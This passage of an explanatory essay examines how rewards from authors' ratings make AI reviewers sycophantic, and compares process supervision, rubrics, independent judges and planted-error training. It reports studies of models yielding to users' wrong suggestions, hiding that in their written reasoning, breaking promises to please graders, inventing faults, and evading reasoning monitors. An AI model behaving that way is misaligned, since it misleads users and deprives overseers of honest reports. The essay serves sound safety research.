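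Hoffmann and colleagues also scored the quality of the written justifications, which correlated with success at the task at −0.03 in the complex version and 0.16 in the simple one. A company that rewarded these participants for their reasons would therefore have favored people who explained well, though they were hardly more likely than others to judge well. But there were few justifications, and all participants earned money for accuracy, so even the comparison group was partly accountable for outcomes.

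Patil and colleagues point to another problem with the older comparisons. Researchers usually promised process-accountable participants an interview about how they had made their decisions, which may have suggested that someone valued their views. Outcome-accountable participants often got no interview, only a bonus for good results. Being treated with respect may therefore explain some of the apparent benefit of process accountability. Independent replications are also rare. In a well-known 1992 experiment, people who answered for their process put less money into a failing project than people who answered for its outcome, but Sluga cites a failed attempt to replicate this result.

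### Forecasters judged on their reasons

All these experiments were short, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month experiment on questions whose answers nobody yet knew, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The experiment randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be held accountable for how they made their forecasts, for their accuracy, or for both equally. Everyone received the same forecasting training, could revise their probabilities at any time, and could write comments explaining them.

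Half of the process score counted habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful each comment was and how well it applied the training. An average of about 11 people rated each comment, and Chang and colleagues removed the forecast first so that raters saw only the reasoning.

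The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Share of comment views that led a reader to revise a forecast |
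|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Forecasters held accountable for accuracy were the most accurate, and their lead over the process group grew during the season. The difference between individuals in the two groups was small, and almost absent on early questions. Chang and colleagues suggest that the accuracy group was freer to try new methods and learn from mistakes. Their forecasters received frequent, unambiguous feedback, which few people who comment on essays get.

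Forecasters who were held accountable for their process wrote more persuasive comments. When readers revised a forecast after reading a comment, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group wrote the comment. Because the process group's comments persuaded more people, they improved accuracy more in total.

Our writer would benefit from an assistant that had learned to explain objections persuasively, since she needs to understand the Christmas problem to fix it. But if the assistant wrongly judged her essay to be nearly ready, it would also be better at convincing her that it was.

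### Does answering for reasons prevent conformity?

None of these experiments tested whether process accountability stops people from telling an audience what it wants to hear. The person who would read about the bugs did not prefer any particular estimate, and the forecasters' raters had no stake in what North Korea did. The researchers varied what people were held accountable for, but not whether they knew their audience's opinion.

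The 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues did the opposite. Everyone with a partner had to justify their opinions, but those who knew the partner's views and wrote down their thoughts first still moved towards those views, so having to give reasons was apparently not enough to prevent conformity. Their position was close to that of someone who has to explain a verdict to an author, although it wasn't a pure case of process accountability because the partner would also see their ratings of each policy.

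Sluga observes that accountability tends to improve judgment when people cannot just conform to a flawed standard. If so, process accountability may have succeeded in the laboratory partly because participants could not guess their audience's opinions.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary both factors in the same experiment. None of the comparisons that Patil and colleagues and Sluga review appears to do this. *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance* (Duh, Lin and Liao, 2016), an experiment with 78 auditors, comes fairly close. In face-to-face reviews, auditors who knew that their supervisor was sceptical of clients' explanations were more doubtful about a client's explanation themselves. But the researchers compared face-to-face review with review by email, not process accountability with outcome accountability.

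The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Raters could mark a moderately poor piece of work, and half of them would first see the high mark its author had given it. Within each half, some raters would expect to explain how they reached their mark, and others would expect someone to compare it with an expert's. Suppose seeing the author's mark raised marks by 0.8 points among raters who expected the comparison, but by only 0.3 points among those who expected to explain their reasoning. Process accountability would then have prevented more than half of the conformity. If the increase were 0.8 points in both groups, process accountability would have prevented none of it.

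Even a good result would not show what happens when the author asks the questions, because people can also conform to the methods their audience favours, as the advertising staff in *Do the Right Thing* did.

### When the author grades the reasoning

Suppose the company asks our writer to ignore the verdict and rate only the argument. Tetlock and Mellers warn that supervisors who already have a view of the right conclusion may let it influence how they judge an analyst's methods. Our writer already thinks her essay is good, and the scientists who found favourable reviews of their own papers better argued may have thought the same of their work.

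This theory can affect her rating even if she sincerely tries to judge each argument on its merits. If the assistant writes that the rise in shop takings gives the essay solid evidence, she will find this convincing because it is her own argument. If it writes that Christmas shopping could explain the rise, she has a reason to look for weaknesses in the objection, and may decide that it is speculative. She would then be checking the objection much harder than the praise.

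She also can't mark the assistant down for leaving out a problem she hasn't noticed. A reply could discuss her opening, structure and conclusion logically, never mention the date of the closure, and still seem thorough to her. Training on many such ratings would make reasoning that ends in praise more common.

Chang and colleagues could hide forecasts from their raters because a forecast is a number, which is easy to delete. A company could likewise delete "nearly ready" from the assistant's comments before asking our writer to rate them. But she would still know from the sentence about Christmas shopping that the essay had a serious problem, because the reasons in a critical review usually reveal the verdict.

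Her rating could still be useful for narrower questions. She can say whether the assistant misread a paragraph, whether she understood an objection, and whether a suggestion gave her something she could act on. A company could use her answers to reward clear explanations and have someone else judge whether the objections were right.

### Rewarding each step

AI developers have a version of process accountability called process supervision, in which they reward a model for the individual steps of its reasoning instead of only for its final answer. Two papers on mathematics established the method. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind found that models trained only on final answers got about as many problems right as models trained on steps. But reliable reasoning required feedback on the steps, or a reward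 model that imitated it. Those methods lowered the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% for the best earlier system.

A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the labels. They then generated 1,860 solutions to each problem and used the reward model to pick one. It picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, against 72% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right.

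A checker could treat comments on an essay in the same way. An assistant that flattered our writer might reason as follows:

1. Shop takings rose after the street closed to traffic.
2. The closure therefore increased takings.
3. The essay's main argument therefore has good evidence behind it.
4. The essay is nearly ready.

The first step is true, but the second does not follow from it. A careful checker would mark the second step wrong, and the assistant would lose reward for that step. Even if our writer had given a thumbs-down, it could not have shown where the mistake was.

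Suppose the assistant says that the opening is lively, the paragraphs follow a sensible order, and the essay is therefore nearly ready. The first two steps are true, but the last is bad because of something the assistant left out. A review can omit the main problem and still read smoothly, whereas an important omission in mathematics usually leaves a visible gap or leads to a wrong answer.

Some ways of combining the scores for individual steps reward leaving steps out. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying together the estimated probabilities that its steps were correct. If a checker is 95% sure of every step, a review with three steps scores 0.95³, or 0.86, and a review with six steps scores 0.74. The shorter review scores higher even though its individual steps are no more likely to be correct. An assistant trained on this score could learn to make a few safe remarks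 and stop, so a developer would also need to reward it for finding what matters.

### Rewarding written criteria

A developer can do this by writing a list of criteria, often called a rubric, for what a good reply should contain. Another AI model usually checks the reply against each criterion, and the points it awards become the reward. The criteria can be the same for every draft or written separately for each one.

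Here is a possible list for comments on our writer's essay, applied to three reviews. The candid review explains the Christmas problem and says the essay isn't ready. The flattering review praises the essay and suggests a livelier opening. The third review mentions the Christmas problem but calls it a detail and says the essay is nearly ready.

| Criterion | Points available | Candid review | Flattering review | Review that plays down the flaw |
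|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to particular passages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a reason for each judgment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discusses both strengths and weaknesses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is clear and respectful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Says that Christmas shopping could explain the rise in takings | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Suggests a way to check, such as the previous year's takings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Says that the essay isn't ready until she has dealt with this | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
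| Total | 10 | 10 | 4 | 7 |

The first four criteria would suit any essay, and all three reviews meet them. A company that used only these would reward the form of good criticism without checking its content. The last three criteria distinguish between the reviews, but someone must find the essay's flaw before writing those criteria. A compromise is to require every review to name the strongest alternative explanation for the essay's main evidence. This works for many essays, though the checker still has to know whether the review chose the right explanation.

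The list ranks the reviews correctly as long as nothing else affects the reward. But suppose the company also counts our writer's approval. In the earlier reward, r = q + b·g, accuracy (q) was either 0 or 1 in her case, so flattery got a higher reward than candor only if her taste for praise (b) was above 1. If the company replaces q with the share of points earned, the candid review gets 1, the flattering review gets 0.4 + b, and the review that plays down the flaw gets 0.7 + b. Playing down the flaw now gets a higher reward than candor whenever b is above 0.3.

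Partial credit can therefore make a fairly mild preference for praise harmful. Suppose an author has b = 0.5, and an assistant initially plays down the flaw in 20% of its reviews and is candid in the rest. Training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of playing it down by exp((0.7 + 0.5 − 1) ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4, which raises the share to 65%. Under the original reward, the same author's ratings would have nearly eliminated flattery.

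The developer could close this loophole by giving no points to a review with the wrong verdict, which would put the threshold back at 1. But the reward would then depend on the verdict again, so the developer would need to know the right one. Alternatively, the developer could keep the author's approval out of the reward, so that b is zero unless the checker is itself inclined to seek praise.

Criteria can also teach flattery directly, as the marking instructions for social harmony did, to a small extent, in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. Adding a reasonable-sounding criterion such as "Encourages the author" to the list above would give another point to reviews that call a weak essay nearly ready.

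### Reasoning that hides flattery

Rewarding good reasoning would be easier if reasoning itself made models less sycophantic. Feng, Chen and colleagues tested this on six older models in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (March 2026). They used about 3,000 questions with right answers and about 3,000 without, including moral dilemmas and nearly 700 items from earlier tests of how models comment on users' work. They asked each question neutrally, then with a suggestion from either the user or "a Stanford professor". The suggestion always differed from the model's neutral answer and from the right answer, if there was one. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning.

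The table shows how often the model switched to a suggested wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly when nobody made a suggestion.

| Model | User's suggestion, direct answer | User's suggestion, with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, direct answer | Professor's suggestion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
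| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

Reasoning reduced switching in five of the six models, often by more than half, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched more often when it reasoned. All six models were more sycophantic on questions without a right answer, which are more like "is my essay ready?", though reasoning usually helped on those too.

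When models gave in to a suggestion despite reasoning, their written reasoning often disguised it. On questions with right answers, the most common pattern was that the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, and the conclusion suddenly switched to the suggested one. Less often, a model made a calculation error or invented a fact that favoured the suggestion. On questions without right answers, the models mostly listed the advantages of the suggested option and ignored its drawbacks.

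These patterns suggest that different kinds of flattery call for different kinds of reward. A checker who reads step by step should notice a wrong sum or a conclusion that contradicts the argument before it. One-sidedness is harder to catch because each statement can be true, as in the review that praised our writer's opening and paragraphs. To penalise it, a developer needs criteria that specify what a balanced answer would include.

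A checker could not rely on style to spot flattery. Feng and colleagues found almost no difference in length, vocabulary, sentence structure or tone between reasoning written with a suggestion and reasoning written without one. Even when reasoning kept a model from following a suggestion it would otherwise have followed, the text usually did not mention the suggestion.

For three of the models, the researchers also used internal activity to estimate which answer the model favoured at different points in its reasoning. Sometimes a model favoured its own answer at first and gradually moved towards the suggestion, so reasoning can lead a model into agreement as well as out of it. Thinking about a partner's views seems to have had a similar effect on Tetlock's participants.

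Feng and colleagues asked models to reason but did not reward them for reasoning well, so their study does not show what such training would do. Rewarding sound steps might remove the contradictions and incorrect sums. It might also teach a model to argue more convincingly for the verdict an author wants. The forecasters who were held accountable for their process became more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

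All of these methods also need reasoning that someone can read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out any reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. A company could still check the comments its assistant sends to our writer, which are always visible. But the assistant might have settled on "nearly ready" before writing them, and then produced whatever reasons the checker rewards.

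## Giving the reward decision to someone other than the author

An author who hopes for praise is badly placed to judge an evaluator's verdicts or its reasons, so a company that rewards either could use an independent judge instead. Workplace research offers some support for this. In Doyle and Goffin's study, raters who answered to an outside consultant were generally more accurate than anonymous raters, but the best evidence comes from factories in India.

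### Auditors hired by the plants they inspect

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

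Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group went on hiring auditors as before. For the other, the researchers made four changes over two years:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
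- They had engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants that still hired their own auditors. These auditors did not know that their readings might be repeated.

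Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney gases. The repeated readings showed that only 41% did. Auditors had reported most readings as just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
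| Repeated particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' and repeated readings, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The new arrangement removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though auditors still reported too many particle readings just under the limit. The improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms, because audit firms that worked for plants in both groups reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them.

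About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new arrangement. The research network J-PAL's summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increased the estimated reduction, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

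The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This makes sense, because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour mainly where plants risked heavy penalties for ignoring them. Our writer has her own reason to act on an honest report, because the magazine may reject a flawed essay.

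### Which changes mattered

All the plants in the new arrangement got all the changes, so the experiment cannot show the separate effects of random assignment, central payment and repeated readings. The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year later. During the first year, auditors reported steadily less pollution at these plants, presumably because the plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at these plants, but not at the others. This suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time.

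The evidence about the repeated readings is weaker. After a college had checked one of an auditor's readings at a plant that hired its own auditor, that auditor's reports on such plants became more accurate. Higher income probably doesn't explain the main result, because audit firms working in both groups had the extra money whichever plant they were visiting.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work only in combination. If plants choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will still get work, even when someone repeats the readings. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can keep the higher fee, skip the measurements and take a side payment from the plant. A company that adopted only one of the changes should not expect results like Gujarat's.

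In 2015 the regulator began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, so neither its staff nor the auditors could choose who inspected whom. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Who pays for a bond rating

Credit ratings provide a test in which the main change was who paid. Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay the money it borrows by issuing bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, while its rival S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978.

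While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a high rating. Nobody assigned the payment schemes at random, but the comparison with Moody's rules out market-wide changes as the cause.

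An independently paid evaluator is not necessarily a better one, however. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. Of the three, S&P gave stricter and more accurate ratings than Egan-Jones, while Fitch's ratings were less strict and no more accurate. An agency's skill and methods evidently matter too, and an editor with no stake in our writer's essay could still be a poor judge of evidence.

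### The same changes in training

A factory owner may know that his plant breaks the law and want a regulator to believe otherwise, whereas our writer wants to know the truth and only hopes it is pleasant. And unlike an auditor, an AI model has no fee to lose. But the incentives are similar enough for the Gujarat changes to be worth adapting, because plants gave more work to lenient auditors, and training makes a model give more of the replies that authors approve of.

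The first step is to take ratings from people who did not write the work. A company could show an editor the essay and two replies, one calling it nearly ready and the other explaining the Christmas problem. The second reply would help the editor see what the first one missed. Our writer normally sees only one reply.

When users decide which conversations to rate, the ratings come only from those who feel like giving them. A company could instead pick conversations at random, with users' permission, and send each to a randomly chosen rater. An author could still ask one assistant after another until one calls her essay ready, as plants once shopped for auditors.

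That kind of shopping makes central payment the hardest change to copy. The equivalent in training is a reward that does not depend on whether users come back, but the company itself depends on users coming back. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators supplied the main reward. Meta also predicted whether a user would continue chatting or click thumbs-up, but used those predictions only to select training examples. The main reward was still not independent of Meta's interests, because the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta's stated goal was to make people use the chatbots more.

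Meta compared each new public version with the old one for a week. Seven of the eight increased use, and depth of engagement rose by as much as 19.4%. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The product was meant for entertainment and companionship, so a cheerful tone may have been appropriate. But if a company asks independent raters to predict users' approval, the reward still depends on that approval.

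User approval can also regain influence after training if a company decides whether to release a version based on how much users like it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

Spot checks are easier to arrange. The company could have a second person judge a random fifth of the drafts without seeing the first rating. A second opinion about an essay can't get as close to the truth as the repeated readings in Gujarat did, though, and one extra opinion may also be too few. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies. A trained reward model matched one randomly picked annotator's choice 60.2% of the time, compared with 59.0% for an untrained one. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the trained model scored 71.0% and the untrained one 66.8%. With only one opinion per pair, the company would barely have noticed the improvement from training.

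### AI raters with written principles

Hiring editors to read thousands of essays is expensive, so developers also use AI models as raters. The developer writes principles for a good reply, then gives the AI rater a prompt, two replies and one or more of the principles, and asks which reply fits them better. The developer can then train a reward model on the AI rater's choices in the same way as on human choices. For comments on drafts, one principle might be "Prefer the reply that identifies the most serious weakness in the main evidence, even if the author will be disappointed."

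An AI rater has no personal stake in the essay, and using one to judge every reply is affordable. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that AI feedback may inherit the biases of the model that provides it. The rater may also be swayed by the author's opinion, as assistants often are, unless the company removes that opinion first. Preferences based on one AI model's replies can also pass on that model's habits. OLMo 3 apparently picked up a readiness to abandon correct answers this way.

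Other biases concern a reply's form. Nie and colleagues discarded pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, because a reward model might otherwise learn to score those features instead of quality. Their reward model also favoured English replies to people writing in Hindi, until Meta collected extra comparisons to correct it. This model had learned from human choices, but a rater working from written principles could have similar biases. A developer can test for some of them by swapping the order of the replies, or padding one with empty sentences, and checking whether the choice changes.

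An AI rater that is independent of the author may still share the evaluator's blind spots if both are built from the same model. Suppose the evaluator and the rater each miss the Christmas problem 30% of the time. Both will miss it 9% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% of the time if they are copies that always make the same mistakes. In the second case, the rater will approve every one of the evaluator's oversights.

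Principles also need testing. OpenAI notes that its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update.

### Pleasing the new judge

The main objection to an independent judge is that the evaluator will learn to please the judge instead of the author. Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors rather than bond issuers, may have catered to investors in this way. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that it tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. Regulations require some investors to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an upgrade lets them earn the higher interest without holding the extra capital.

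In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether AI models learn to please the grader, meaning whatever scores them. When the grader rewards helping users, a model that aims to please it is hard to distinguish from one that aims to help users, so the researchers made the two aims conflict.

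The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned, for example, that graders prefer single quotation marks in code and users prefer double. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never how a model should respond. If both copies then wrote code in the style they believed graders preferred, the researchers could conclude that beliefs about graders influenced the models more than beliefs about users did.

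The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the developer or users. The method correctly identified the first two in all four kinds of test, but the user-pleasing model in only one. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for capability, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and a set of fictional EU laws. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the models' behaviour changed much less over the run.

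In another test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the model had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version was more honest than the other when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it thought the grader did not. A company that tested the late version only under a grader known to value honesty would have greatly overestimated its honesty.

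These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The trend was weak or uncertain on some of the coding tests, and the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. None of the tests involved comments on a person's work. Still, the results suggest that reinforcement learning can produce conformity by anticipation as well as by selection, since the late version acted on what it believed the grader wanted. Developers now watch for explicit signs of such anticipation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded.

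An evaluator trained on editors' ratings might learn that editors like every review to propose an alternative explanation for the evidence. It would then suggest Christmas shopping to our writer as an explanation, but it might also invent a weak objection to a sound essay. Independent judges don't face the author's disappointment, so they could encourage needless fault-finding.

The objection also applies to authors' ratings, because an author who supplies the reward is a grader too. A model that seeks reward will try to please whoever supplies it, and this will do less harm if that person usually prefers accurate comments. In Gujarat, auditors who wanted to satisfy the new judge had to report what the instruments would show. Using many different raters could also help, since a model would find it harder to learn any one rater's tastes. But it would still learn the tastes they share, such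 as the preference for padded reviews that Goldberg and colleagues found among independent researchers.

### What the judge doesn't know

An independent judge may know too little about what the work is for. This wasn't a problem for the Gujarat auditors, because the legal limits were public and applied whatever the plant was trying to achieve. But suppose the magazine our writer has in mind requires a named source for every figure. An editor who doesn't know this could overlook a missing source, and so approve of an assistant that overlooked it too.

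The reward r = q + b·g can be extended to compare the effects of a judge's ignorance and a judge's liking for praise. Suppose a judge misses the flaw in a share m of flawed drafts and therefore takes the flattering verdict on those drafts to be accurate. An honest verdict then earns an average reward of 1 − m and a flattering one earns m + b, so training increases flattery whenever 2m + b is above 1. The table uses invented values of m and b, with flattery starting at 20% and β = 0.1.

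| Who decides the reward | Share of flaws missed (m) | Taste for praise (b) | 2m + b | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author who can easily check the comments | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1% |
| Author who cannot check them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 97% |
| Independent judge who knows the work's purpose | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | Almost 0% |
| Independent judge who knows little about it | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 3% |
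| Independent judge who misses most flaws | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 65% |

A judge who doesn't care about praise can still train an assistant to flatter if she misses more than half the flaws. An author who likes praise but can check the comments may therefore be a better judge than an outsider who knows little about the work. The choice of judge should depend partly on how easily the author can check the comments.

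The company can also give the judge more context. Meta's annotators saw a description of each chatbot's character and the conversation so far before they rated a reply. For an essay, the author could state the intended readers, the magazine's rules and the deadline, and the company could pass these on to the judge without her opinion of the draft.

Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors may need to stay with the same client for more than a year because they need time to learn its books. An editor could similarly follow one writer through several drafts, but might come to like her and want her to succeed. Replacing the editor after a fixed term would limit this risk, though the new editor would know less about the writer's work.

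A judge can also be wrong about a draft for reasons that only the author can explain. The company could send her explanation to the judge and ask whether it changes the rating, which would use what she knows and still leave the decision to someone else.

### What developers disclose about user ratings

Users cannot easily find out how far companies have moved towards independent judges. OpenAI's fullest account of how it uses ratings appears to be the pair of notices it published after withdrawing the GPT-4o update in spring 2025. In the first, OpenAI said that it uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach its models how to apply the principles in the Model Spec. Users' approval therefore still helped to determine what the written principles meant in practice. In the second, OpenAI called the ratings "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

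Anthropic's statement that it may train on rated conversations is less specific. Meta's researchers have published more, including the weights they tried on predicted hearts. They also list the five user reactions they considered for the social chatbots: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. Nie and colleagues call using such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

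As of late 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly how much weight it gives users' ratings in its current models, or whether it treats a rating differently when the user wrote the work under review. Our writer therefore can't tell whether her thumbs-up for "nearly ready" will become part of a reward, help the company choose between two versions of its assistant, or have no effect.

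## Scoring the evaluator against what proves true

An assistant can earn its reward by writing what the person who decides it likes, whether that person is an author or an editor. A company could instead tie the reward to the facts, as the colleges in Gujarat did when they repeated the auditors' readings. It could plant an error in a piece of work and check whether the evaluator finds it. It could also measure how much the work improves after the evaluator's comments, or ask for the author's rating only after she knows how things turned out.

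### Planting errors

The best-known early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to add subtle bugs to programs ChatGPT had written. Each contractor explained the bug in writing and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor, who already knew what a good critique should mention, then ranked several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI used these rankings for CriticGPT's preference training.

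The reward was still a human opinion, but knowing about the bug made the opinion more reliable. Contractors agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse. The rankings were still somewhat biased, because each contractor's own explanation of the bug was one of the critiques to be ranked, and contractors usually rated their own higher than other people did.

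CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The training also helped with other kinds of work. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who read its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without a critique lowered the rating that much for 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

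Newer methods can plant errors without contractors. In *SPC* (2025), one model inserts wrong steps into solutions to reasoning problems and another learns to spot them. To confirm that a step is wrong, a third model finishes the solution many times from the original step and many times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error if far fewer attempts succeed from it than from the original.

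Our writer's essay already has the Christmas problem, so a company can't plant it there, but it could plant errors in other people's work and train her assistant on that. For example, it could take a sound article that compares a street's December takings with those of the previous December, and delete the comparison. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test built from 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that current models found them immediately, and making good ones required deleting text as well as changing it.

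Suppose the assistant earns 1 for pointing out the missing comparison in the altered article, 1 for finding no serious fault in the original, and 0 otherwise. The author's taste for praise no longer affects the reward, so a flattering review of the altered article earns 0. An assistant that always flatters averages 0.5 over the two versions, as does one that always complains about the comparison. One that can tell the versions apart averages 1.

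Our writer benefits only if the assistant also finds faults that nobody planted. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than natural ones, so the two kinds are not interchangeable. But their training also helped with natural bugs, which CriticGPT detected better than a version of ChatGPT given a similar amount of training.

### Critics that invent faults

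A critic that earns points for finding faults has a reason to report as many as possible. Suppose an assistant gets 1 point if any of its objections matches the planted fault. One carefully chosen objection has a 50% chance of matching. Ten hasty objections, each with a 10% chance, together have a 65% chance of including a match, so the hasty review scores higher on average. If the company deducts 0.1 for every false objection, the careful review scores 0.45 on average and the hasty one −0.25.

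McAleese and colleagues saw this trade-off in practice. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than ChatGPT did, but many more than human reviewers did. Contractors who edited its critiques removed some of these problems.

Training can make the problem worse even when a computer checks the results. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to repair programs with known bugs. One version of the reward depended only on whether the repaired program passed its tests. The other also depended on how many of the known bugs the model fixed and what share of its edits were necessary to fix them. The researchers then asked the models to fix 1,512 correct programs. The table shows how often each model left a correct program unchanged.

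| Model | Before training | Rewarded for passing tests | Also rewarded for precise repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |

Both rewards produced about the same share of successful repairs, so the greater restraint did little harm. The restraint was still far from complete, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, also left only 48% of the correct programs alone. Asking a model to fix a program implies that the program is broken, so these figures probably overstate how often the models would find fault if asked only for an opinion.

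Tests of reviewers increasingly count false alarms too. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers and also gave each AI reviewer clean copies. A reviewer that objects to everything would do well on the altered papers but badly on the clean ones.

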